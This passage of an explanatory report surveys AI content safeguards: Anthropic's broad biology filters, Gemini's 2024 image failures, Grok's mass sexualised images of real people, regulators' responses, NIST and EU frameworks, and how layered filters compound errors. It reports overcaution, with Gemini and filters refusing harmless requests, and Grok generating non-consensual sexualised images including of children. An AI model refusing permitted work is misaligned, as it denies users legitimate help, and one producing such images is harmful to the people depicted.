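This is a good compromise for organisations with the staff to run it, though smaller companies will probably stay with the default. It could also affect accuracy, because hospitals have strong reasons to refuse retention and their staff ask many of the questions that biology classifiers get wrong. If Anthropic learns about false positives mainly from the data it keeps, it may be slower to find the ones that affect hospitals unless the hospitals report them.

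### Releasing first and refining later

In June, Anthropic chose to release Fable with overly broad safeguards and refine them while people used it. In August, it defended the decision by arguing that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the majority who never ask about biology. The decision mostly hurt biologists and security specialists, who had the least use of the new model while Anthropic worked on the filters.

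Delaying the model's release would have spread that burden across all users, because everyone would have had to wait. It would also have given Anthropic time to measure which legitimate users its classifiers stop, and to include wrongful fallbacks, broken down by language and profession, in its test of whether the filters were ready.

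## Image generation failures at Google in 2024 and xAI in 2026

Anthropic built its filters and access tiers before it released Claude Fable, and they mostly erred by blocking too much. Two image generators failed more publicly. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity and refused harmless requests. Google had added a fairness measure without catching these side effects. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. xAI first responded by restricting access, after the harm had spread.

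### Google's account of the Gemini failure

Gemini began generating images of people at the start of February 2024, and Google withdrew the capability about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

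The pictures that caused the outcry included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also reported that Gemini appeared to refuse to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Musk, called Google "woke".

Raghavan said the failures had two causes. Google's tuning for variety did not account for requests where variety was plainly wrong, and the model became much more cautious than Google intended, treating some harmless requests as sensitive. He denied that Google wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group. The excess caution is consistent with his denial, because a model that treats any mention of race as sensitive could refuse to draw white people even if Google had set no rule against drawing them. Such a model should also have refused some requests for other groups,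 but Google published no refusal rates that would let outsiders check.

Raghavan's post is a frank but short admission. It leaves out how many requests went wrong, how Google did the tuning, and what it had tested before launch. Google promised "extensive testing" before turning the feature back on but did not describe the tests.

The fault in the tuning resembles the weakness of demographic parity, which does not take the correct answer into account. Measuring the mix of people across many pictures makes sense for a prompt like "someone walking a dog", where no particular ethnicity is correct. But when the prompt asks for German soldiers in 1943, a model can score well for variety by producing historically inaccurate pictures.

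### How two working measures can fail together

Raghavan describes the two faults separately, but we can infer that they probably made each other worse. A user who asks for Vikings and gets people of the wrong ethnicity will probably try again and name the ethnicity, and an overcautious model may refuse that request. In that case, the safety measure blocks the obvious way to correct an error that the fairness measure caused.

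The two measures can also interact inside the software. Suppose an image service has a step that adds an ethnicity to requests that leave it open, followed by a safety filter. The filter wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests that mention no ethnicity and 10% of those that mention one. The safety team tests it on requests as users write them, almost none of which mention ethnicity, and finds a false positive rate of about 1%. The fairness team switches the filter off and confirms that the pictures show a good range of people. Both teams approve the release. In the live service, the first step adds an ethnicity to 60% of requests, and the filter now wrongly refuses:

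0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%

Neither team made a mistake in its own test. The extra refusals appear only when both measures run in the order users encounter them. Google hasn't said whether Gemini worked this way, so the example shows only how such a failure can happen.

### The test that would have shown it

Google needed to test the whole application with both measures switched on, as Singapore's GovTech does when it sends prompts to a finished chatbot. The test set also had to include harmless requests with different correct results:

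| Kind of request | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the people open | Someone walking a dog | A range of people over many pictures |
| Names a group | A Black teacher, a white vet | The group requested, with equal refusal rates |
| Sets a time and place | Viking sailors | People who fit the setting |
| Sounds sensitive but isn't | A family at a funeral | A picture |
| Asks for forbidden content | The safety team's own test set | A refusal |

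Gemini's reported failures were in the rows between the first and the last. Those rows go untested if the fairness team measures only variety, which covers the first row, and the safety team measures only refusals of harmful requests, which covers the last. For requests that name a group, testers can change only the group and see whether the model draws the Black teacher but refuses to draw the white one. Researchers have tested hate speech filters in the same way.

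Such a test needs few requests. If 4% of the historical pictures were wrong, 100 historical requests would reveal at least one error about 98% of the time. Google's error rate is unknown, but users found the problem within weeks through ordinary use, which suggests it wasn't rare.

A single test before launch might still have missed the refusals. Raghavan wrote that the model became too cautious "over time", which could mean during development or after release. If it happened after release, Google would have had to repeat the test on the live service and look for a rising refusal rate on the same harmless requests.

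### What Grok allowed and how many images it made

Grok has its own app and website and a public account on X. In late December 2025, X users could ask that account to alter a photo of another person, and it posted the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Many came from requests to undress or sexualise women and children.

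Conger and colleagues took the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The reporters then ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find those that contained women and the other to identify which were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. In the centre's results, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. The centre applied that share to all 4.6 million images from the period:

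12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

The two estimates differ partly because Conger and colleagues counted only women, while the centre counted men, women and children. The centre also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error would move the larger figure by only about 30,000 either way, but classifier errors could matter much more. Neither method could establish whether the person in a picture had agreed to it, so both estimates count sexualised images and are only indirect evidence of how many were non-consensual.

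The estimate for children is less precise. The centre found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The 23,000 is a central estimate and uses the centre's own definition, not a legal one, so Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, goes too far in calling it a minimum count of child sexual abuse material. Even the low end of the range would mean about 1,700 such images a day.

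None of these figures include the number of requests Grok refused, so outsiders can't calculate a true positive rate for whatever filters it had, or tell whether a filter was weak or missing.

### The limits X added in January

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to users who pay for premium features. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure for the reduction or for the share of the remaining images that were sexualised. People without a subscription could still use Grok's image tools elsewhere.

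X added another limit on 14 January, saying it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk wrote the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. X and xAI didn't answer the Times's questions.

Under the new rule, Grok's account mostly stopped dressing women in bikinis, but it still produced pictures of them in other close-fitting clothes. The rule didn't cover Grok's app or website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cited reports that the app was still digitally undressing real people after the change. Reuters later found that Grok would make sexualised images even when told that the person hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal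 hate content* (2026).

The first gap arose partly because the rule describes a kind of clothing, while the harm is a sexualised picture of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. A risk taxonomy based on that harm would have covered pose and context as well as clothes. A filter can't detect consent, so X would have needed a cautious substitute, such as refusing every sexualised edit to a photo of a real person. That would also block some adults who edit their own photos, but this is a lesser harm.

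### What regulators have done so far

Canada has produced the clearest findings. On 15 January, the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, started two complaints against X Corp. and xAI (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). On 11 June, he found that both companies had broken the country's private-sector privacy law. According to his office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), the tool launched without proper safeguards or enough thought about harm to privacy.

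xAI launched its image tool, Grok Imagine, in July 2025 but didn't complete the privacy impact assessment until March 2026, according to the law firm MLT Aikins' *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*. Privacy Commissioner Dufresne also found that the finished assessment did not accurately reflect the risks to security, safety and privacy, and recommended that xAI suspend the tool until it had suitable safeguards. Dufresne said the companies did not accept the recommendation, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

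In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, it called X's new content limits "a welcome development" (Ofcom, 2026) but kept investigating. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

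By October, Ofcom had reached no finding on Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X corrected a fault in its age checks for pornography that was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that British law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. This gap in the law is similar to the one in X's own limits, which did not cover the separate app.

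The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is investigating whether X sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk, and that one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. As of early December, the Commission had not ruled on this.

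Some governments acted faster by restricting access to Grok. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked it in January and lifted their blocks within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after the companies added or promised safeguards.

The EU has since banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, against these images (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A subscription requirement alone would be unlikely to count as adequate. Enforcement may be uneven at first because Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for it, according to Members of the European Parliament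 quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The Digital Services Act requires a platform to assess its risks and respond to them, which leaves room to argue about what belongs in the assessment. The ban adds to this by requiring a safeguard against a specific harm, whatever a company's own assessment concludes, although Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another rule when it hasn't finished enforcing the Act.

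### Why restricting access doesn't replace a filter or an impact assessment

Restricting a tool to paying users reduces the number of people who can use it but leaves the tool unchanged for those who pay. Anthropic's restricted tier for Claude requires applicants to go through vetting, while a subscription shows the company only that someone has a working payment card. The card may help police identify an offender after the image has been made, and that may deter some people.

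Suppose an image service receives 100,000 requests a day, and 40,000 of them would sexualise a real person without consent. A payment limit removes 90% of both harmful and harmless requests. A filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones.

| Control (hypothetical) | Harmful images made per day | Harmless requests lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 0 |
| Payment limit | 4,000 | 54,000 |
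| Filter | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Both | 200 | 54,120 |

The payment limit greatly reduces the number of harmful requests, but 40% of the remaining requests are still harmful, and the company now earns subscription fees from the people who make them. If people who want such images are more willing to pay than other users, that share will rise. The filter leaves half as many harmful images as the payment limit and blocks far fewer harmless requests. The payment limit would prevent more harm only if the filter caught fewer than 90% of harmful requests.

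Even with both controls, the service makes 200 harmful images a day. A company should use an impact assessment to decide whether that is tolerable, and for sexualised images of children it clearly is not. An assessment can lead a company to leave out a capability altogether, such as editing photos of real people. Google tuned its image generator to avoid depicting real people in 2024, which shows that a major developer had recognised this risk nearly two years before the surge on X.

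An assessment also has to consider people who don't use the product. The women and children in the altered photos had no say in how Grok worked, and many may never have opened it. Rules about who can have an account don't help them, and neither do tests of user satisfaction. A team that started by listing everyone the tool could affect would have identified them quickly. It would also have had to list every place where the tool was available, which might have kept X from restricting one account while leaving the app open.

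### Tools that failed and tools the companies didn't use

Google used a fairness measure and a safety measure, and both produced bad results in ordinary use. It is less certain whether Google also failed to test them together. It may have run such a test and missed the problem, which would call for better test prompts, or seen the problem and launched anyway, which would call for a release process that managers can't easily override.

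The stronger evidence about xAI and X concerns tools they didn't use in time. Canada's findings establish that the image tool ran for about eight months without a completed privacy assessment. X also left Grok out of its risk reports, although the Commission has yet to decide whether this broke the law. Other claims are weaker. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit alleging that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle concludes that the companies removed guardrails or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, but no regulator has confirmed this judgement about their motives.

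Some of the tools that xAI and X did use also failed. The content rule missed close variants of the images it was meant to block, and Dufresne found the March assessment inaccurate. Requiring an assessment is therefore not enough unless someone outside the team checks it against the product. That check could have started well with X's record of complaints and removed images.

The companies' willingness to suspend image generation mattered more than better classifiers or fairness metrics, which would have done little for Grok while nobody at xAI had to use them. Google turned off all images of people while it worked on the faults, which also blocked harmless pictures. Dufresne recommended the same step to xAI, arguing that a pause gives a company a reason to fix the problem quickly. Without a pause, xAI could keep the tool running while it worked on safeguards, and any delay harmed the people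 in the photos. Dufresne said the measures should have been in place "at the outset, not after the fact", and called for stronger powers to make xAI comply, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

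## The NIST generative AI profile and the EU code of practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised companies to set up policies and mechanisms to prevent non-consensual intimate images about a year and a half before people used Grok to sexualise photos of strangers. This voluntary advice appears in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the generative AI profile, which covers both fairness tests and technical safeguards. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which is backed by legal duties. Together, the two texts cover most of the measures that were missing at Google and xAI, but they offer much less guidance on using the result of one measure to change another.

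### NIST's twelve risks and four functions

The profile applies NIST's general framework for AI risk, published in 2023, to models that generate text, images and other content. NIST divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and decisions about how much risk to accept. Map covers working out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers responding to the results.

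NIST names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of privacy
- environmental damage
- harmful bias
- unhealthy reliance on AI systems, or unjustified aversion to them
- misinformation and disinformation
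- cyberattacks
- breaches of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive images
- components from suppliers that nobody has properly checked

The list includes only risks for which NIST saw existing evidence in 2024, so it leaves out speculative dangers from more advanced systems.

Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* counts more than 200 suggested actions in the guidance. Each has a code and a set of tags. MS-2.11-002, for example, is the second action under part 2.11 of the measure function, and its tags cover harmful bias and dangerous content. A pharmacy worried about bias can pick out every action with that tag and use them as a checklist. NIST warns that some actions suit developers but not deployers, so a pharmacy that rents its model can skip most of the actions about training data.

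### Harmful bias and weapons information compared

NIST's definition of harmful bias includes stereotyped output and worse performance for some groups, languages or dialects. People often disagree about which gaps between groups count as harm, so NIST focuses on cases where the AI leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it. For example, a customer who trusts a chatbot that works badly in their language may get worse advice than they would have got by phoning the shop.

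NIST cited studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. Those studies are more than two years old, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable this June with almost all biology questions blocked.

The table gives the main actions that NIST suggests for each risk.

| Function | Harmful bias | Weapons information |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Put people with different backgrounds on incident response teams | Set minimum criteria for release, plan how to halt a dangerous system, involve national security professionals |
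| Map | Define acceptable uses with social and cultural experts, check that test data represents real users | List foreseeable illegal uses |
| Measure | Run bias benchmarks and fairness metrics, test with different groups, ask affected communities | Check how the system handles requests about weapons, test whether people can get around the safeguards |
| Manage | Rebalance data, re-rank outputs or retrain | Check outputs for weapons content |

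NIST gives more detailed advice on measuring bias than on measuring weapons risks. It recommends tests with vague prompts such as "leader" or "bad guys", which can reveal what kinds of people a model depicts by default, and suggests that staff label a sample of live traffic to measure how often the system produces demeaning content. NIST is clearer about release and shutdown decisions for weapons risks, because it tags the actions on minimum release criteria and on halting a system for weapons information but not for bias. A company that followed the tags literally could therefore have a rule for blocking a release after a failed weapons test but no rule for a failed fairness test.

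The tags also don't link safety filters to bias. NIST recommends regularly reviewing guardrails and testing whether people can get around them, but tags neither action for bias. It does recommend comparing results across demographic groups and measuring false positives, as the dialect audit of image filters did, but for content provenance, meaning watermarks and other methods of showing where a picture or text came from. This is probably because the profile grew out of a working group whose four topics were governance, provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure, with no separate topic for filters.

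The NIST profile could still support testing a filter for fairness. It recommends metrics such as demographic parity for any process that relies on generative AI and produces a category or a number. A language model that reads the pharmacy's policy and returns "allowed" or "forbidden" fits that description. But the recommendation doesn't mention filters, so the pharmacy's staff would have to make the connection themselves.

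### What has happened to the profile since 2024

NIST wrote the profile under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework, according to a notice NIST has added to that framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

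The instruction names the general framework, not the profile, but the profile depends on the framework and contains similar material. One of the profile's 12 risks is largely about misinformation, another covers carbon emissions, and a heading taken from the framework calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity. The instruction doesn't mention fairness testing, and a company can compare a filter's error rates across dialects without a diversity policy, but a cautious government contractor might drop both the testing and the policy.

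On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment, as the successor to version 1.0. SI stands for super intelligence, which NIST now uses in its titles instead of AI. The draft keeps the four functions of version 1.0. The profile's action codes follow version 1.0's numbering, so companies that built checklists around those codes may have to match them to the new framework.

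Two other recent NIST projects deal with dangerous capabilities and incidents. In November, NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The same month, it published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports findings from a May workshop with more than 400 participants and lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as work still to be done. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, the pharmacy would have the record of the conversation and the developer would understand the model, so they would need each other's help to find the cause.

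### What the EU Code requires and of whom

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that develops a general-purpose AI model, and companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they meet them. They may use other methods instead, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, so the one-year grace period has ended.

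The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter applies to all developers of general-purpose models. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, lists the chapter's three measures: keep documentation of the model up to date, give relevant information to those entitled to it, and protect the quality and integrity of that information. A standard form sets out what to record.

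The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The chapter excludes systems that other companies build on these models, so the pharmacy has no duties under it, even if its chatbot runs on one of the world's most capable models.

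A developer that signs the chapter must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must evaluate the model throughout its life, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Possible safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it to vetted users first. The developer must keep checking that these safeguards work. It will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

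Incident reporting has the most precise rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that developers must look for incidents in media reports, research and databases, and give users and downstream companies a clear way to report them. The developer has between 2 and 15 days to notify the authorities, depending on severity. It must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The chapter doesn't bind the pharmacy, but the pharmacy can use the developer's reporting channel to send evidence if its chatbot seriously harms someone.

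### Where the AI Act deals with bias and fundamental rights

The Code's safety chapter requires developers to consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a problem has to be very large to qualify. A filter that blocks twice as many harmless messages in one dialect as in another probably wouldn't qualify, so the chapter is not the main place to look for rules on discrimination.

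Most of the Act's rules on bias apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination or affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to correct them. Some organisations that use these systems must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. These organisations include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The rules for high-risk systems take effect later than those for general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models have a smaller duty to describe in their documentation any methods they use to detect bias in training data.

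This division leaves a gap in the rules for many chatbots. A bank must assess how its credit-scoring model affects people's rights because the model is high-risk, but the bank's chatbot probably isn't high-risk if it explains mortgages and makes no decisions. Similarly, a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk, but a pharmacy chatbot that repeats medicine leaflets probably isn't. For both chatbots, the developer of the underlying model has to manage weapons risks, but the Act may not require anyone to check whether the filter treats customers equally.

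### Which measures the two texts connect

The Code connects its safety measures to one another fairly well. A developer defines levels of risk in advance and states which safeguards each level requires. If an evaluation shows that a model can help a novice grow a pathogen, the developer already knows that it must add a biology filter before release. A serious incident can lead the developer to repeat the assessment. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for the safety framework that signatories must write, which includes safety margins, readiness for serious incidents, triggers for reassessing the framework and a log of changes.

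But this sequence contains no step for checking whom the new filter blocks. The developer has to show that the filter stops enough dangerous requests, and could do so without finding out, for example, that it blocks nurses who write in Arabic three times as often as those who write in English.

The NIST profile covers both subjects but mostly lists actions side by side. At least 14 actions are tagged for both harmful bias and weapons information. Many of these are general activities, such as commissioning independent evaluations or asking communities which uses are unacceptable. One exercise can serve both purposes, which saves money, but the bias results don't necessarily reach the team that runs the weapons filter.

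A few actions do carry results from one step to another. NIST suggests sharing test results with the people who approve releases, linking new AI policies to existing legal and compliance work, and recording how public feedback affected the decision to launch. The most useful action is measuring the share of recommendations from security checks that the organisation carries out. If the pharmacy's security testers made 20 recommendations and engineers completed 12, the rate is 60%. NIST suggests this measure only for security, but the pharmacy could calculate the same figure for recommendations from its fairness tests. A much lower rate would show that engineers treat those recommendations as optional.

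### How companies' safety frameworks scored

The best evidence on whether developers make these connections in practice comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Some criteria counted for more than others, but the four groups had equal weight.

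Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The other seven scored between 8% and 18%, and the median was 18%. The last column of the table combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
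| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

A company that copied its competitors' best commitments would score 54% overall, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow most easily from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

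Several criteria assess how companies link their measures. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to pair a sign of danger with a required level of protection. For example, a company might write that if its model helps novices complete half the steps in a laboratory test, its filters must block more than 99% of attacks. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets of this kind for its safeguards against misuse. None scored above 50% for explaining why these pairings would keep risk acceptable, and none scored above 10% for using adversarial test results to update its account of how harm could happen. The companies had many of the right measures, such as tests, filters and monitoring, but their documents rarely explained how a result from one would change another.

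These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with good practices and a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, and they note that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The assessment predates the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. It also covers only catastrophic risks, so a high score wouldn't mean a company tests its filters for fairness.

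Companies can also fail to keep written promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025, after releasing Grok 4. The model had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

### What developers leave out of their documentation

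Model cards have the same weakness on a larger scale. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

A pharmacy choosing a model most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation, because they should show where the model fails and what the evidence is. The training section is probably easier to complete, since the developer already has the details. Many models on Hugging Face come from individuals and small teams, so these results don't apply to the long system cards that major developers publish.

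*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that adoption of model cards and system cards is uneven and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It also points out that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow systems. A general chatbot has thousands of intended uses, whereas a loan model has one, which its developer can describe in a paragraph.

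### Paperwork and audits

Critics of compliance rules argue that companies will write documents instead of making their systems safer, and the two official texts give this argument some support. Many of NIST's suggested actions begin with verbs such as "document" or "establish policies", and a pharmacy could complete dozens of them without sending its filter any test messages. xAI's late and inaccurate privacy assessment of its image tool is an example of what the critics fear.

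But Canada's privacy commissioner could fault that assessment only because there was a document to compare with the product. Outsiders likewise noticed that thresholds were missing from xAI's framework because they had kept the draft. Experts seem to value this kind of scrutiny. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The ones that stood out were incident reports and information sharing, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release, all of which depend on records. The survey collected opinions, though, and didn't test whether the measures reduce harm.

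How much a record helps an auditor depends mostly on how specific it is. If the pharmacy writes that it "regularly tests its filter for fairness", an auditor can confirm little more than that tests took place. If it writes that the filter wrongly blocks no more than 2% of harmless messages in any of five languages, the auditor can check 1,000 harmless messages in each. If 60 of the Polish messages (6%) were wrongly blocked, that would show the statement is false. The pharmacy must also have kept the messages, the filter's decisions and the version of the policy in force at the time.

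The law can discourage this precision. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A company that promises to keep successful attacks below 1% risks a fine if 3% succeed, and it could greatly reduce that risk by promising only "appropriate safeguards" instead. Regulators could remove this incentive to be vague by specifying which figures every framework must contain, including the filter's error rates for different groups of users.

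## Proposed architectures for combining many checks

The NIST profile and the EU Code list many measures but rarely explain how the result of one should change another. Several researchers have tried to fill this gap with architectures, or overall plans for how the parts of a system fit together. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) starts from values such as fairness and turns each into a measurable limit. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the places in a system where a guardrail can act, and *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) starts from the decisions a system has to make about each request. Whichever plan a company follows, it has to deal with how errors combine when many checks run on the same message.

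### How errors add up

Suppose the pharmacy runs five filters on every message and blocks the message if any of them flags it. Each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one filter makes a mistake by another no more likely, the five together block:

1 - 0.99^5 = 4.9% of harmless messages

For customers who write in a particular dialect, each filter wrongly flags 5%, and the five together block 22.6% (1 - 0.95^5). The gap between the two groups is only 4 percentage points for each filter, but almost 18 points for the whole stack. Auditors have measured gaps larger than 4 points in single filters.

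The same multiplication makes a stack very good at catching harmful messages. If each of five filters independently misses 20% of them, all five miss only 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. But if the filters all miss the same messages, the stack still misses 20%, the same as a single filter.

| Five filters, each of which | Errors independent | Errors fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages | 4.9% blocked | 1% blocked |
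| Wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages | 22.6% blocked | 5% blocked |
| Misses 20% of harmful messages | 0.03% missed | 20% missed |

A small blind spot shared by every filter can account for nearly all of the stack's misses. Suppose every filter misses the same 5% of harmful messages, perhaps because those messages use new slang, and the remaining misses are independent. Each filter still misses 20% overall, but the stack misses about 5%, more than 150 times the rate if all misses were independent.

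The pharmacy could reduce wrongful blocks by blocking a message only when at least two filters flag it. If the filters' errors were independent, the stack would then block 0.1% of harmless messages from one group and 2.3% from the other, and it would miss 0.7% of harmful ones. That is a good tradeoff, but it works only for filters that look for the same harm, since a privacy filter can't confirm a flag for self-harm.

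### Evidence that blind spots are shared

Engineers tested the assumption that failures are independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, hoping to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson found that such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and reports a comparable result for programs written by AI. Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to 12 models and found that combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

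Buying filters from different suppliers may help less than it seems. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which language models from different vendors gave the same answer in most of the cases that both got wrong. The research covered general models rather than specialised safety filters, but many newer filters are language models.

A company can measure how much its filters' misses overlap by sending the same prompts to every filter, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does. Suppose two filters each miss 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts. If they were independent, they would both miss about 40. If they both miss 120, the second filter catches only 80 of the 200 prompts that got past the first, half of the 160 expected from independent filters. Each filter's miss rate is 20% in both cases, so only the joint test reveals the difference. Running harmless prompts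 from each group through the same test gives the stack's false positive rate for that group.

### The Social Responsibility Stack

Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo, argues that organisations rarely express values such as fairness as binding numerical limits. His design has six layers. One of his examples is a system that helps an emergency department decide which patients to see first.

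| Layer | Purpose | In the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Value grounding | Turn a value into a measurable limit | Cap the difference between groups in missed urgent cases |
| 2. Impact modelling | Work out whom the system affects and how use will change | Look for symptoms that are rare in the data, and for time pressure that makes staff rely on the system |
| 3. Design-time safeguards | Build the limits into the model and software | Train the model to narrow the gap, and send uncertain cases to a clinician |
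| 4. Behavioural feedback | Help users judge when to trust the system | Show uncertainty, and count how often staff overrule it |
| 5. Continuous auditing | Compare live measurements with the limits | Track errors by group and how often staff review decisions |
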